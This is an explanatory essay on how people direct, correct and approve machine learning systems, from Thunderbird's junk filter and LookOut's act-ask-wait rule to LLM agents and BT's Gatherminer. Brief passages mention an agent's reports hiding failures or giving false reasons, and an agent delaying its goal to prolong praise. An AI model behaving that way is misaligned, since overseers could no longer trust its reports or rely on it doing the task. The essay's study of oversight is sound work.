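# Human-in-the-loop design of machine learning systems: how people direct, correct and question models as the models grow more capable

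## What it means to keep a person in the loop of a learned model

"Human in the loop" usually means that a person labels, corrects, chooses or approves while a machine learning system trains or runs. A shopper who tells a website to stop recommending crime novels is in the loop, and so is a programmer who lets an AI system delete a folder. Designers must decide which steps the software takes alone and what a person can see and change. When models were weak, a person's knowledge was usually more reliable than the model's output, and the main problem was getting that knowledge into the model. Many models now work faster and more accurately than the people who supervise them, and it is unclear which forms of human control still work.

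### A spam filter and its user

The junk filter in Thunderbird, a free email program, is an everyday example of a model with a person in the loop. According to Mozilla's help page *Thunderbird and Junk / Spam Messages*, users train the filter by marking messages as Junk or Not Junk. Each marked message is a training example, which pairs an input (the message) with the answer the user wants. The program uses these examples to build a model, here not much more than a record of how often each word appears in junk and in good mail. When a new message arrives, the model uses its words to produce a prediction, junk or not junk, and a confidence, which is a number for how strongly the evidence supports that prediction.

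Graham, in *A Plan for Spam*, an essay of 2002, gave a recipe for the arithmetic. Every word gets a probability *p* that a message containing it is spam, which the program estimates from mail the user has already sorted. The filter then combines the most telling words in the message:

$$P = \frac{p_1 p_2 \cdots p_n}{p_1 p_2 \cdots p_n + (1-p_1)(1-p_2)\cdots(1-p_n)}$$

Suppose a short message has two suspicious words, with spam probabilities of .95 and .90, and one word that is new to the filter. Graham gives unknown words .4, a value he found by trial and error. The top of the fraction is then .342 and the bottom .345, so *P* is about .99. Graham treats anything above .9 as spam, and adds that the exact threshold hardly matters because few messages score in the middle. (Thunderbird's default is also 90, according to a reply in *"Loosen up" junk protection*, a thread on Mozilla's support forum.)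 The formula counts each word as separate evidence, but spammy words tend to appear together, so a *P* of .99 does not imply that the filter errs once in a hundred such messages.

When the filter puts a good message in the junk folder, the user clicks Not Junk. The click overrides the prediction, restores the message, and gives the model a new training example. The user's control over the filter is limited, though. The filter learns only from marks, so deleting a piece of junk teaches it nothing, and someone who marks junk but never marks good mail will get a poor filter. The filter also treats a mark only as evidence, and Mozilla warns that it may still let through a message much like one the user has already marked. For people who want a guarantee, Mozilla recommends hand-written rules and a whitelist of trusted senders.

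### Who controls the learning

In Thunderbird, the user picks which messages to mark. Other arrangements are possible, and researchers distinguish them by who decides what the model learns from.

In active learning, the system chooses which examples a person labels. An active junk filter would ask the user about messages it scores near .5, since labelling a hard case usually improves the model more than labelling another obvious lottery scam. The model then needs fewer labels to reach a given accuracy. *Power to the People* (Amershi, Cakmak and colleagues, 2014), a review of research on people who train such systems, reports that this works well when paid labellers answer questions for long stretches, but less well with people who have their own purposes. In a study that Cakmak ran, participants taught a robot new concepts by example. The robot learned faster when it chose the questions,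 but participants found the constant questions annoying and lopsided, and some reported that they began to "turn their brain off". They also lost their sense of how the robot was learning, which makes it harder to judge later whether it has learned the right thing.

Interactive machine learning shares control in short cycles. The user gives some input, the model updates at once, and the user sees the effect before giving more. Amershi and colleagues add that each update is small and changes only part of the model's behaviour, so that users can see what their last input changed. As an example of the older way of working, they describe machine learning specialists who sorted proteins into families with the help of biochemists. The specialists produced a grouping, held a meeting, heard that two proteins did not belong together, adjusted the parameters and called another meeting. The cycle is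 shorter in Crayons, a tool that Fails and Olsen introduced in 2003 for separating an object in a picture from its background. The user paints a few strokes over a hand and a few over the wall behind it, the software immediately redraws its guess for the whole picture, and the user paints again wherever the guess is wrong. Most people who tried it said they concentrated on the parts the software had misclassified.

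Dudley and Kristensson (2018), in *A Review of User Interface Design for Interactive Machine Learning*, call the user the main driver of this process, though the software may still choose which items to show the user for review. They see the method as having an advantage when users start without labelled data or cannot say in advance exactly what they want. Users can also learn from the model's output. A professional cellist who was training a model to recognise her gestures found out this way that her bowing was less precise than she had believed.

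In machine teaching, a person who knows the subject decides which examples to teach the model, in what order, and often which features of them matter. An office manager teaching a junk filter about fake invoices might show it real and fake ones side by side and tell it to use the sender's address and ignore the greeting. There is some evidence that people want to teach this way. In a 2007 study that Amershi and colleagues describe, Stumpf and colleagues showed people paper mock-ups of an email classifier that explained its predictions, and asked for any feedback that might fix its mistakes. They collected about 500 pieces of feedback, much of which went well beyond labels.

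A teacher's habits also affect the model. People who train software agents by reward give more praise than criticism, and Knox and Stone showed that this can make an agent avoid the goal its teacher intends. If reaching the goal ends the task, the praise stops too, so an agent that maximizes its total reward over the long run gets more by delaying. Dudley and Kristensson note that users are also inconsistent, that their idea of the concept changes as they teach it, and that users who don't notice this blame the system for the resulting poor model.

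Thunderbird's filter is an example of interactive machine learning. It is closer to machine teaching when a user follows Mozilla's advice and deliberately marks several good messages a week.

### Training a model or approving its output

In all these arrangements, the person changes the model. "Human in the loop" also commonly describes a person who approves or rejects the outputs of a model that has finished training. For example, an employee might have to release good messages quarantined by a junk filter that never updates. The employee's click looks the same as the click in Thunderbird, but if an identical message arrives tomorrow, the filter will quarantine it again.

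"Human in the loop" has two current meanings. *A Survey of Human-in-the-Loop for Machine Learning* (Wu, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) uses the phrase for adding human knowledge to get an accurate prediction model at the lowest cost. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026) uses it to mean that a person approves every consequential action before an agent takes it. An agent is a model that carries out many steps with tools, such as running commands, with little direction in between. In this second usage, a person who only monitors the agent and steps in when something goes wrong is "on the loop", and a person is "out of the loop" when the agent acts alone.

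Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, trace the confusion over the term "human in the loop" to separate histories that have merged. In aviation, the human is an operator who must prevent accidental harm. In work on autonomous weapons, it is the person who authorises a grave action, and in machine learning, the person whose input becomes training data. The user of an AI agent today may have all three roles at once, under the same name.

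Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) think the term "human in the loop" is harmful. The title of their paper, *Humanwashing*, is modelled on "greenwashing" and refers to companies and commentators mentioning a human in the loop to make a system sound safe, without showing that the human has any effect. Wilson and colleagues point out that a loop is a path that returns to where it began. A remotely controlled machine has one, because its sensors send data to a controller, the controller drives the motors, and the sensors detect the resulting movement. An operator can be part of that loop. A system that scores loan applications has no such loop, because information comes in from many places and a decision goes out, but nothing routinely flows back to the sources. They also distinguish a control loop from an information loop. Keeping someone "in the loop" at work normally means keeping them informed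 without expecting them to act, so the term gives little assurance that the person has control.

They allow one exception, interactive machine learning, where feedback does go back into the model. But they say that even these learning loops "are not designed to provide oversight", and that such systems are nowhere near deployment in consequential settings. They advise anyone who meets the phrase to ask whether the person acts during training or during decision-making and, if during decision-making, what evidence there is that the person changes anything.

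The spam filter makes a decent test of this. Thunderbird has the return path: a mark changes the word counts, the counts change the next prediction, and the user sees that prediction and can mark again. In Gmail the path is longer. According to Google's *Report spam in Gmail*, the company receives a copy of each message that a user reports and may analyse it to protect users from spam, so one person's report joins a very large pool. Neither case refutes the claim about consequential settings, since a lost newsletter is a small harm. (Dudley and Kristensson do cite interactive systems for auditing insurance claims and for reviewing medical evidence, the second of which cut reviewers' workload by about 40%. Those are research projects, but the stakes are not trivial.)

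The warning about oversight is sound, because users can correct only the messages they look at. If a job offer sits unseen in the junk folder, nobody corrects the error, and the model keeps treating its classification as correct. Mozilla therefore tells users to check the folder daily or weekly. This is oversight in the ordinary sense, but the learning loop does nothing to ensure that it happens.

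However, one click on Not Junk is both training and decision-making. Approval can also give a person real control without a loop. If a programmer refuses to let an agent delete a folder, the folder survives whether or not the model learns from the refusal. The critique is therefore stronger against the word "loop" than against approval itself. The value of a person's approval depends on whether they can tell a bad output from a good one and whether their refusal has any effect.

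### Levels of automation

Human factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, had a finer vocabulary for this long before language models. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, used a ladder of ten levels, which grew out of Sheridan and Verplank's earlier work on remotely controlled undersea vehicles. At the bottom the person does everything, and at the top the computer decides and acts while ignoring the person. Three rungs in the middle matter most for the systems people use now:

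- Level 5: the computer suggests an action and carries it out if the person approves.
- Level 6: the computer gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
- Level 7: the computer acts, then tells the person.

If the person is busy or asleep, a level 5 machine does nothing, while a machine at level 6 or 7 goes ahead. A junk filter that moves messages by itself and leaves them in a folder for inspection is close to level 7. Most people accept this because moving an email is easy to undo.

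Parasuraman and colleagues also split a task into stages (gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out) and let each stage have its own level of automation. This refinement gets less attention than the ladder. Sheridan himself remarked in 2000, with some concern, that people had taken the published levels more seriously than he expected. A single ladder also implies that any gain in the machine's autonomy reduces the person's control, which is false for some well-designed tools.

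Approval at level 5 protects against errors only if the person would refuse a bad suggestion. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's output even when it is wrong. Parasuraman and Riley class this overreliance as misuse of automation and link it to monitoring failures and biased decisions.

### From one label to many actions

A spam filter is easy to check because it gives each message one label, and the user can read the message and decide whether the label is right. Relins and Birks (2026), writing about policing in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, argue that safety practice developed around narrow systems like this. A face-matching system or a risk score has a fixed task, so developers can count its errors and break them down by group. Free text has no settled standard of correctness. A model's summary of a witness statement may omit the detail that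 mattered even if every sentence is true; in their words, "no single element need be wrong for the whole to mislead". An officer would have to read the original statement to catch the omission, and then the summary would have saved no time. The problem extends to program code, even though a computer can test it automatically. Relins and Birks cite a 2025 study by Rein in which code that passed its tests was often still unfit for use.

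An agent gives the person more to check, including its plan, each tool it calls and the results. Mitchell and colleagues observe that all this arrives faster than anyone can meaningfully review it. An early mistake can spread through the later steps. The agent's own report is an unreliable substitute for watching it work, because the report may hide failures or give reasons that did not drive the agent's actions. The person checking is usually also the user, who started the agent so they could think about something else.

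Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, adapted the ladder to this situation and named its five levels after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. An operator directs every action. A consultant supplies expertise and preferences while the agent leads, an approver hears from the agent only when it fails or reaches a risky step, and an observer can only watch. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting a company's agents by risk, adopts the same roles and calls for stricter governance at the higher levels. Feng and colleagues list how to keep an approver's approvals from becoming meaningless as an open problem.

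The nine cases are ordered roughly by what the model can do. The first is LookOut, a 1999 email assistant that had to decide when to act, ask or wait. Next come tools for training small models and making charts, followed by decision aids, conversational models, the coding agents of 2026 and the European law that requires someone to oversee high-risk systems.

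## LookOut: when a system should act, ask or wait

LookOut was an add-on for Microsoft Outlook that tried to notice when an email called for a meeting and to start scheduling it. In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), Horvitz used it to work out how software should behave when it is unsure what its user wants. In a mixed-initiative system, either the user or the software may take the next step. When a user opened a message, LookOut could do nothing, ask whether the user wanted to schedule something, or open the calendar without asking.

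The choice depended on *p*, the probability that the user wanted to schedule something or check the calendar. LookOut estimated *p* by classifying a message's text with a support vector machine, which learns a boundary between two classes of examples. Horvitz and his colleagues first trained it on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to the calendar. After that, it learned from its user. When the user opened the calendar soon after reading a message, LookOut stored the message as a relevant example. Users therefore labeled messages in the course of their work, unlike users of Thunderbird's junk filter, who label them deliberately.

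When LookOut decided to act, it searched the message for a date and time. It interpreted relative dates from the day the sender wrote the message, so "tomorrow" in yesterday's email meant today. It then opened the calendar and drafted an appointment for the user to edit and save, which was the most it would do on its own.

### Software agents and direct manipulation

Horvitz was responding to a dispute about whether interfaces should do things for people or help people do things themselves. *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997) contains excerpts from two public debates between Ben Shneiderman and Pattie Maes that year. Maes, of MIT, argued for software agents, which in the 1990s meant programs that learn a person's habits and act for them without waiting for a command. Shneiderman, of the University of Maryland, defended direct manipulation, his term for interfaces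 that let people act on visible objects, see the results immediately and reverse their steps.

Shneiderman cared most about responsibility. He thought people would take responsibility for their decisions only if they understood the display and could predict what the system would do. He also doubted that programmers could anticipate everything a person might notice. In one of his examples, odd lines of dots appeared in a chart of 4,700 young offenders' cases. His team suspected a bug, but the dots were drug arrests, all from one day in one county.

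Maes argued that people had to delegate at some point because they had more to keep track of than they could handle, much of it on a web that changed constantly and had no tidy structure to chart. She said she wouldn't fix her own car even if the engine had a perfect interface, and she didn't mind giving up control over the details if the mechanic did a decent job. But she rejected the choice in the debate's title, because an agent can't predict every film its user might like, so the user still needs a good interface for looking up films directly.

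In one of the debates, Maes suggested that autofocus cameras like Shneiderman's were a kind of agent. A colleague was photographing that debate with Shneiderman's camera, and most of the pictures came out with the speakers blurred and the poster behind them sharp. Shneiderman used the comparison to argue that agents don't always do what people expect, and that using them well takes some knowledge. He accepted part of the blame for not explaining the camera, and suggested that the photographer and the manufacturer might share the rest.

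The UIST conference's *Direct Manipulation vs. Interface Agents* (2026), which announces a rematch scheduled for 4 November 2026, says that neither side won. Direct manipulation remained the basis of touchscreens and dashboards, while agents spread under other names, such as recommender systems and copilots. Maes is still optimistic about agents, but in MIT Media Lab's *AI Agents Are Here. How Much Should We Let Them Do?* she complains that engineers optimise them technically and neglect "human-design issues".

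### The decision rule

Horvitz's answer to the dispute was to decide case by case, using expected utility. A utility is a number for how good an outcome is for the user. Write *G* for the case where the user wants to schedule something and ¬*G* for the case where they don't. Acting (*A*) and not acting (¬*A*) then have these expected utilities:

$$EU(\text{act}) = p\,u(A,G) + (1-p)\,u(A,\neg G)$$

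$$EU(\text{wait}) = p\,u(\neg A,G) + (1-p)\,u(\neg A,\neg G)$$

Each is a straight line in *p*. If we set them equal and solve for *p*, we get the threshold above which acting is better than waiting:

$$p^* = \frac{u(\neg A,\neg G)-u(A,\neg G)}{[u(\neg A,\neg G)-u(A,\neg G)]+[u(A,G)-u(\neg A,G)]}$$

The numerator measures how much worse it is to act than to wait when the user doesn't want help. The second bracket in the denominator measures the harm of failing to act when the user does want help. The threshold is therefore high when an unwanted action is worse than a failure to help.

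Asking, which Horvitz calls dialogue (*D*), adds a third line, $p\,u(D,G) + (1-p)\,u(D,\neg G)$. A question delays help that the user wants, so it is usually worth less than simply acting in that case. If the user doesn't want help, a question is usually less annoying than an unwanted action. Suppose the utilities are as follows:

| | User wants to schedule | User does not |
|---|---|---|
| Act | 1 | 0 |
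| Ask | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Wait | 0.2 | 1 |

Acting is then worth *p*, waiting 1 − 0.8*p*, and asking 0.7 + 0.1*p*. If the system couldn't ask, it would switch from waiting to acting at *p* = 1/1.8, or about 0.56. Waiting and asking are worth the same at *p* = 0.3/0.9, or about 0.33, and asking and acting are worth the same at *p* = 0.7/0.9, or about 0.78. A system that can ask therefore waits below 0.33, asks between 0.33 and 0.78, and acts above 0.78.

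Suppose the user is busy, and a question is worth only 0.6 if they want to schedule and 0.5 if they don't. The line for asking drops to 0.5 + 0.1*p*, and both thresholds move to 0.56, where all three options are worth the same. At any other probability, either waiting or acting is better than asking. The system stops asking because the interruption now cancels out the benefit of the answer, even though the system is no more certain about what the user wants.

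Maes had used two thresholds several years earlier. In *A Learning Interface Agent for Scheduling Meetings* (Kozierok and Maes, 1992), the user sets one confidence level above which the agent shows its prediction and a second, usually higher, above which it acts without checking. The user can add conditions, for example that the agent may act alone only when the meeting is far enough away. *Learning Interface Agents* (Maes and Kozierok, 1993) calls these the "tell-me" and "do-it" thresholds. The agent calculates its confidence by comparing how closely the present situation resembles past ones in which the user did the predicted thing and past ones in which the user did something else. This score is useful for ranking predictions, but it is not a probability, so nobody could use it to calculate the right thresholds from the consequences of right and wrong actions, as Horvitz's method allows.

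### How design changes the thresholds

Horvitz lists twelve principles, and the ones that bear on control also change the utilities in the rule.

He wants users to be able to start and stop a service easily. LookOut kept an icon on the screen that a user could click when the system failed to offer help. A missed opportunity then does less harm, so the system should interrupt less often. If waiting when the user wants help is worth 0.6 instead of 0.2, the system in the example should wait until *p* reaches 0.6.

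A system can act with less certainty when users can easily recover from its bad guesses. A LookOut user could dismiss an unwanted offer by closing the message or, in the version with speech, by saying "nah" or "go away". If an unwanted action is worth 0.5 instead of 0, the system should act when *p* is at least 0.5 and ask only when *p* is between 0.33 and 0.5. This shifts some of the user's control from approving actions beforehand to correcting them afterwards. That works well when mistakes are easy to see, as when a calendar opens on top of an email, but less well when a junk filter hides a job offer in a folder.

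LookOut could also do less when it was unsure. If it couldn't find a definite day and time in a message, it showed the most likely week and left the rest to the user. This made a wrong guess less harmful, because even then the user was usually in roughly the right part of the calendar.

Users who didn't trust any of this could run LookOut in manual mode, where it acted only when they clicked. They could still have it show a red check mark whenever it would have acted, and see a summary of the intended action by moving the cursor over the icon. Someone could watch it for a week like this before deciding whether to let it act. (LookOut also had a mode with a talking animated character, the kind of interface Shneiderman had warned would mislead users and weaken their sense of responsibility.)

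### Choosing the moment

Even a correct offer of help can come at a bad time. Horvitz's team recorded how long people looked at a message before calling up the scheduling service themselves. The delay changed little among short messages, rose steeply with length among medium ones and levelled off among long ones. In the sample Horvitz plots, which comes from a single user, every delay is about ten seconds or less. LookOut's default timing model was based on such data, but users could instead have it learn their own pace or wait for a fixed time.

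If a user ignored a question, LookOut waited, made an apologetic gesture and disappeared. It waited longer when *p* was high, or when it heard the user say "hmmm". Because LookOut took silence as a no, its questions were safer than a time-limited veto, where the machine goes ahead unless someone objects.

Timing matters differently for an AI agent that works for an hour on one request, because much of that hour may be wasted if the agent asks only at the end which of two file formats the user wanted. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) cites a 2004 experiment by Adamczyk and Bailey, which showed that the timing of an interruption affects how well people do their task. The paper adds that recent decision rules for language-model agents imply that timing matters but come without measurements of the effect.

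Apart from the timing data, Horvitz's paper reports no measurements of LookOut in use, so it doesn't show that people scheduled meetings faster or with fewer mistakes. Kozierok and Maes's evidence is similarly limited, because they tested their agent on simulated data from a hypothetical professor, her director and six students.

### Calculating what a question is worth

The worked example gave the utilities of asking, but recent systems calculate them from what the answer would change. An assistant that knows whether the user wants to schedule can do the right thing, which is worth 1 either way. The values of 0.8 and 0.7 therefore equal the value of a perfect answer minus a penalty of 0.2 for asking a user who wants help, or 0.3 for asking one who doesn't.

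Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, apply this idea to language models, whose users make requests like "book a flight to London" that leave open far more than a yes or no. Let *b* be the assistant's current beliefs about what the user wants, and *V*(*b*) the expected utility of the best action given those beliefs. The value of a question *q* is the average improvement over its possible answers *y*:

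$$\text{VoI}(q) = \sum_y P(y)\,V(b_y) - V(b)$$

Here *b<sub>y</sub>* stands for the beliefs after hearing answer *y*. The assistant asks the best available question if its value exceeds a fixed cost *c*, and otherwise acts. A question has no value if every possible answer would lead to the same booking, even if the answer would reveal a lot about the traveller. Dong and colleagues estimate these quantities by prompting the language model for probabilities over what the user might want, having it simulate answers, and prompting it again for revised probabilities.

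The researchers tested the rule on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight recommendation and online shopping, using GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. A correct diagnosis earned ten times the reward of a correct animal guess, and the assistant kept asking questions for longer when diagnosing. The rule matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. One alternative was to act once the model's stated confidence passed a threshold, but this worked well only if someone had tuned the threshold for the task and the penalty for asking.

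LookOut did less well when the penalty for asking a question was higher. In one set of games with Gemini, it scored 5.01 at a penalty of 0.05 per question, against 3.65 for the best alternative. At a penalty of 0.20 it scored −0.96, while an assistant that never asked scored 0. An assistant that calculated the value of each question exactly would ask only when it expected to gain, so on average it shouldn't do worse than one that never asked. The loss probably comes from errors in the model's estimates of what its questions were worth.

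*Value of Information* treats acting as the end of the exchange, but users often correct an assistant after it has acted. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) includes those corrections in the calculation, because they also tell the assistant what the user wants. On ambiguous factual questions, the system asked fewer clarifying questions when the simulated user could correct its answer, and needed fewer questions and corrections in total. The other methods tested didn't adjust this way. In a set of simulated household tasks where nobody could correct the result, the system satisfied 56–59% of the user's hidden preferences. A model fine-tuned to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions.

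Both methods rely on a language model's guess at how much an answer will help. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) introduces a benchmark, Ask2Decide, that measures this independently. It uses planning problems that a solver can solve exactly, but in which some facts are known only to a simulated operator. The solver computes how much each missing fact could change the best plan, so the benchmark can check whether an agent asked about the facts that mattered.

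### What changes with a stronger model

A stronger classifier would give more messages a *p* near 0 or 1 and fewer a *p* between 0.33 and 0.78, so LookOut would ask its users fewer questions. They would be better off, provided that *p* is calibrated and a wrong action does no more harm than before. A drop in questions therefore doesn't by itself mean that people have lost control.

A model is calibrated if the user wants to schedule something in about 90% of the messages to which it gives a *p* of 0.9. Suppose it gives 0.9 when the true figure is 0.6. The system then acts, which is worth 0.6 on average, when asking would have been worth 0.76. The user can't tell from the lack of questions whether the assistant is accurate or overconfident, because either kind would stop asking.

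Some evidence suggests that this is a practical problem. Dong and colleagues found their models reasonably calibrated when guessing animals but less so in medical diagnosis, where the stakes are higher. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues gave GPT-5.4-mini increasing amounts of reasoning effort and let it decide when to ask. Above the "low" setting it asked very few questions, and its answers improved little and unevenly. They suggest that the model used the extra reasoning mostly to compose a better answer and little of it to check whether it had understood the request. They saw similar trends in other reasoning models, but the models they tested were small, and larger ones may behave differently.

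One remedy is to give the model better probabilities. In one experiment from *Calibrate-Then-Act* (2026), a model must either answer a factual question immediately or look something up first. It receives estimates of how likely it is to be right with and without the lookup, and each step of delay multiplies the reward by a discount factor. With a factor of 0.9, a lookup that raises the chance of a correct answer from 0.70 to 0.85 is worthwhile, because 0.9 × 0.85 is about 0.77, which is more than 0.70.

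Developers also give stronger models more powerful tools. LookOut's worst mistake was a window that the user had to close, but an AI agent can spend money or delete files. Suppose an unwanted action is worth −9 instead of 0 and everything else in the example stays the same. (Horvitz uses a scale from 0 to 1, but only the differences matter.) Acting is then worth 10*p* − 9 and beats asking only above *p* = 0.98. A system with a well-calibrated *p* of 0.95 should now ask, though it would have acted under the old utilities. So a model can become much more accurate and still need to ask more often, if its developers give it more consequential tasks.

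### Who sets the utilities

LookOut came with default utilities, but users could change them or set the two thresholds directly. Horvitz points out that choosing a threshold implies a judgement about utilities. If the system can only act or wait, a threshold of 0.9 means that an unwanted action is nine times as bad as a missed one. Most people would struggle to say how much worse it is for LookOut to open a calendar window they don't want than to fail to open one they do, but if they keep the defaults, they accept the designers' estimate.

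Maes and Kozierok let the user set a separate threshold for each kind of action, so someone could require more confidence for actions that are harder to reverse. This seems a better fit for AI agents than a single threshold. The newer systems treat the burden on the user more crudely. Dong and colleagues apply the same penalty to every question and say that modelling mental effort realistically is still an open problem. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues let the user configure the penalties, but in their question-answering experiment they base the penalty on word count and exempt messages under a set length.

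The people affected by a system's threshold for asking for help may not be the ones who set it. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, mention that when staffing is tight, OpenTable, a restaurant-booking company, can adjust the thresholds at which its AI customer-service agents pass a case to a human. A customer with the same problem might then reach a person on Monday but not on Saturday, only because fewer staff are working.

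Expected utility also takes no account of permission, so if *p* is high enough, a system following the rule will act whether or not anyone has authorised it. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) extends Horvitz's comparison to four options: staying silent, asking, offering a suggestion or draft that the user can reject, and acting. It subtracts separate penalties for interruptions, questions, mistaken actions and loss of privacy. It also forbids an agent to act on the outside world, whatever the benefit, if the agent doesn't know whether it has authorisation, though it may ask for it. Coding agents' permission prompts also let the user approve or reject an action before the agent carries it out, however confident the model is.

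### One person and several agents

LookOut's user dealt with only one system. In his 2007 essay *Reflections on Challenges and Promises of Mixed-Initiative Interaction*, Horvitz anticipated one person coordinating many semi-autonomous machines, which would have to agree among themselves when to ask that person for guidance. Wang and colleagues study a version of this that already exists. In their example, a programmer is running two coding agents, and both have stopped because they need information. One needs the time zone that defines a business day, and the other needs the rule on whether a customer can combine a coupon with a loyalty discount. The programmer can answer only one at a time.

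In the model, an agent that lacks a piece of information can ask the person, search old records, or do work that doesn't depend on the answer. Each failed search makes the next one less likely to succeed. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the answer is in the records, and that each search has a 50% chance of finding it if it is there. The first search has a 40% chance of success. After one failure, the chance that the next search succeeds falls to about 33%, and after two it falls to 25%, so at some point it is better to ask. An agent with plenty of other work may do better to ask early, because it can keep working while it waits for a reply.

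Wang and colleagues prove that no rule that treats each agent separately can be optimal, because every question delays the answers to the others. They propose a method that estimates how much each pair of tasks would delay each other. In 864 synthetic cases, its average cost was within 0.07% of the optimum and 18–31% below that of three standard rules for when to ask. They assume that the person's answers are always correct, and they have a central controller, rather than the person, choose which agent's question the person answers next.

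## Gatherminer and BrainCel: training a model as a dialogue

LookOut's decision rule assumes that a user either wants to schedule a meeting or doesn't, but someone analysing data may not yet know what they want to find. Sarkar's Cambridge doctoral thesis, *Interactive analytical modelling* (2018), studies how such people could train and use models without programming skills or training in statistics. He built two prototypes: Gatherminer, which helps analysts find and explain patterns in measurements over time, and BrainCel, which predicts missing cells in a spreadsheet. He describes using them as a dialogue in which neither the person nor the computer is the final judge of what is correct.

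### The argument from debugging

Sarkar starts with ordinary programming. A programmer knows what a program should do and finds bugs by comparing that with the code and its output, which he calls the direct channel. The programmer can also get information about the program through an indirect channel, such as a chart of its memory use, but often doesn't need to.

According to Sarkar, training a model differs in three ways. The model is a mass of numbers that nobody can understand by reading. The person training it is often not a programmer. And the goal is unknown or ill-defined, since nothing specifies which song a music service ought to play next. People who can't read the model have to rely on the indirect channel. Without a known right output, nobody can be certain that an output is a bug. The system can't prescribe the person's next step either, because if it could work out that step,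 it could take it without the person. The most it can do is supply information that helps the person make decisions, such as which examples to add or whether to use the model yet.

One of Sarkar's own tasks tests this argument. A teacher gives an A for exam scores of 75 or more, a B for 50 to 74 and a C for lower scores, and trains a model on exams she has graded. If the model gives a B for a score of 80, it is wrong, and she has no reason to reconsider. She still can't read the model and may not know how to fix it, so information about it would help her. So the first two premises are enough to justify the indirect channel. The claim that neither side is the judge depends on the third premise, which is false here.

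An unknown goal is also different from an ill-defined one. A user may not know the species of a flower, but a botanist could identify it. Whether a pattern in a company's fault reports is interesting depends on what the analyst cares about, and that can change as the analyst sees more of the data. Sarkar's claim is more convincing in this second case, but the analyst still decides what is interesting, so "dialogue" seems to describe how people reach a judgement better than it describes who makes it.

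The dialogue can also mislead. Boukhelifa, Bezerianos and colleagues point out in *Challenges in Evaluating Interactive Visual Machine Learning Systems* (2020) that people sorting data into groups may change their criteria after seeing the system's suggestions. The user and the model then agree more, but the user may have either learned something about the data or just gone along with the software.

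### Teach and Try

The grading task comes from a study of Teach and Try, a spreadsheet prototype from 2014 with two buttons. The teacher selects some rows she has graded and presses Teach, which turns them green and adds them to the training data. She then selects empty cells in the grade column and presses Try. The software trains a model to predict that column from the others and fills in the cells. If the cells already contain grades, perhaps from a new colleague, the software keeps them and colours them green if they match its predictions or red if they don't.

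Sarkar preferred the label "Try" to "Fill" or "Apply model" because it implies that the computer might fail, and he thought it would evoke empathy. He partly credits the word for what users came to understand about the limits of statistical prediction. That is plausible, but he didn't test the same software with a different label.

The study had 21 participants, mostly administrative staff at Cambridge and BT, the British telecommunications company. Thirteen had no background in statistics or machine learning. After watching two demonstrations, participants did the remaining five tasks alone, and they were a median of 2.9 seconds faster on the second task of a kind than on the first. When asked afterwards why the computer might make mistakes, the 13 novices most often mentioned too few examples and bad or contradictory training data (seven cases each). These are sensible answers, but Sarkar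 didn't ask the question beforehand, so some participants may have already known this.

Some participants were confused about what to select before pressing Try. Three selected whole rows, and two selected everything except the column they wanted to fill, as if telling the computer to try using that data. The labels were also inconsistent, because the user teaches but the computer tries. In BrainCel, Sarkar renamed the buttons "Learn" and "Guess", which both describe what the computer does. "Guess" still signals that the result may be wrong.

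### Gatherminer: explaining what the analyst selects

BT has about a million devices on its network and records their faults every day. Its analysts look for device types with unusual fault histories, and for something those types have in common, such as a region or a kind of customer. They can't search for a particular pattern because they don't know in advance what it looks like.

Gatherminer shows each history as a row of coloured cells, one for each point in time. When the analyst presses Gather, the software reorders the rows so that similar histories are next to each other. By default, it compares values on the same day and, with less weight, on nearby days. It then looks for an order that keeps the total difference between neighbouring rows small, though not necessarily the smallest possible, because finding the best order is as hard as the travelling salesman problem. Patterns that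 were scattered across hundreds of rows now appear as blobs and streaks of colour.

The analyst selects the rows that look interesting and presses Explain. The software labels the selected rows "interesting" and all the others "not interesting", then trains a decision tree to tell them apart. The tree splits the rows by whichever attribute best separates the two groups, then splits each part the same way. In a BT dataset that Sarkar disguised as car faults, one path through the tree led to turbocharger faults at Volkswagen dealerships in rural Belgium. A simpler bar chart showed that about 60% of the selected rows involved corporate customers, compared with 20% of all rows.

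Gatherminer also draws the tree as nested rectangles. A rectangle's size shows how many histories a rule covers, and its colour shows what share of them the analyst selected. A small, deep blue rectangle represents a rule that fits the selection well but is based on little data, and the analyst must decide whether it means anything.

The analyst decides what is interesting, but the reordering affects which patterns are easy to see. The analyst has to supply a JavaScript function to change how Gatherminer measures similarity, which Sarkar concedes is unsatisfactory for people who can't program.

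Sarkar compared Gatherminer with Tableau, a commercial charting tool, in a study of six BT analysts who used Tableau regularly and had never seen Gatherminer. Each analyst did five matched pairs of tasks, with one task in each pair done in Gatherminer and the other in Tableau. Every dataset contained 500 artificial series, mostly random noise, to which he had added two to four kinds of spike or dip. Each kind was tied to a single attribute value.

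With Gatherminer, the analysts found an additional 50% of the patterns and an additional 66.7% of the correct explanations (both medians). They found patterns a median of 110.5 seconds sooner and correct explanations 181.5 seconds sooner. On a ten-point scale, their confidence that they had found all the patterns rose by a median of 6.5 points, and their confidence in their explanations by 8.

The differences are large, but the tasks suited Gatherminer. Real faults often have several causes, and analysts normally know something about their data. Sarkar used meaningless attribute names because prior knowledge would have made the tools harder to compare. One analyst using Tableau said, "Here, I'm lost." The study therefore doesn't show how much Gatherminer would help the same analysts with their own network. The statistical tests also appear to treat the 30 pairs of tasks as independent, but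 they came from only six people, so the very small p-values overstate the evidence.

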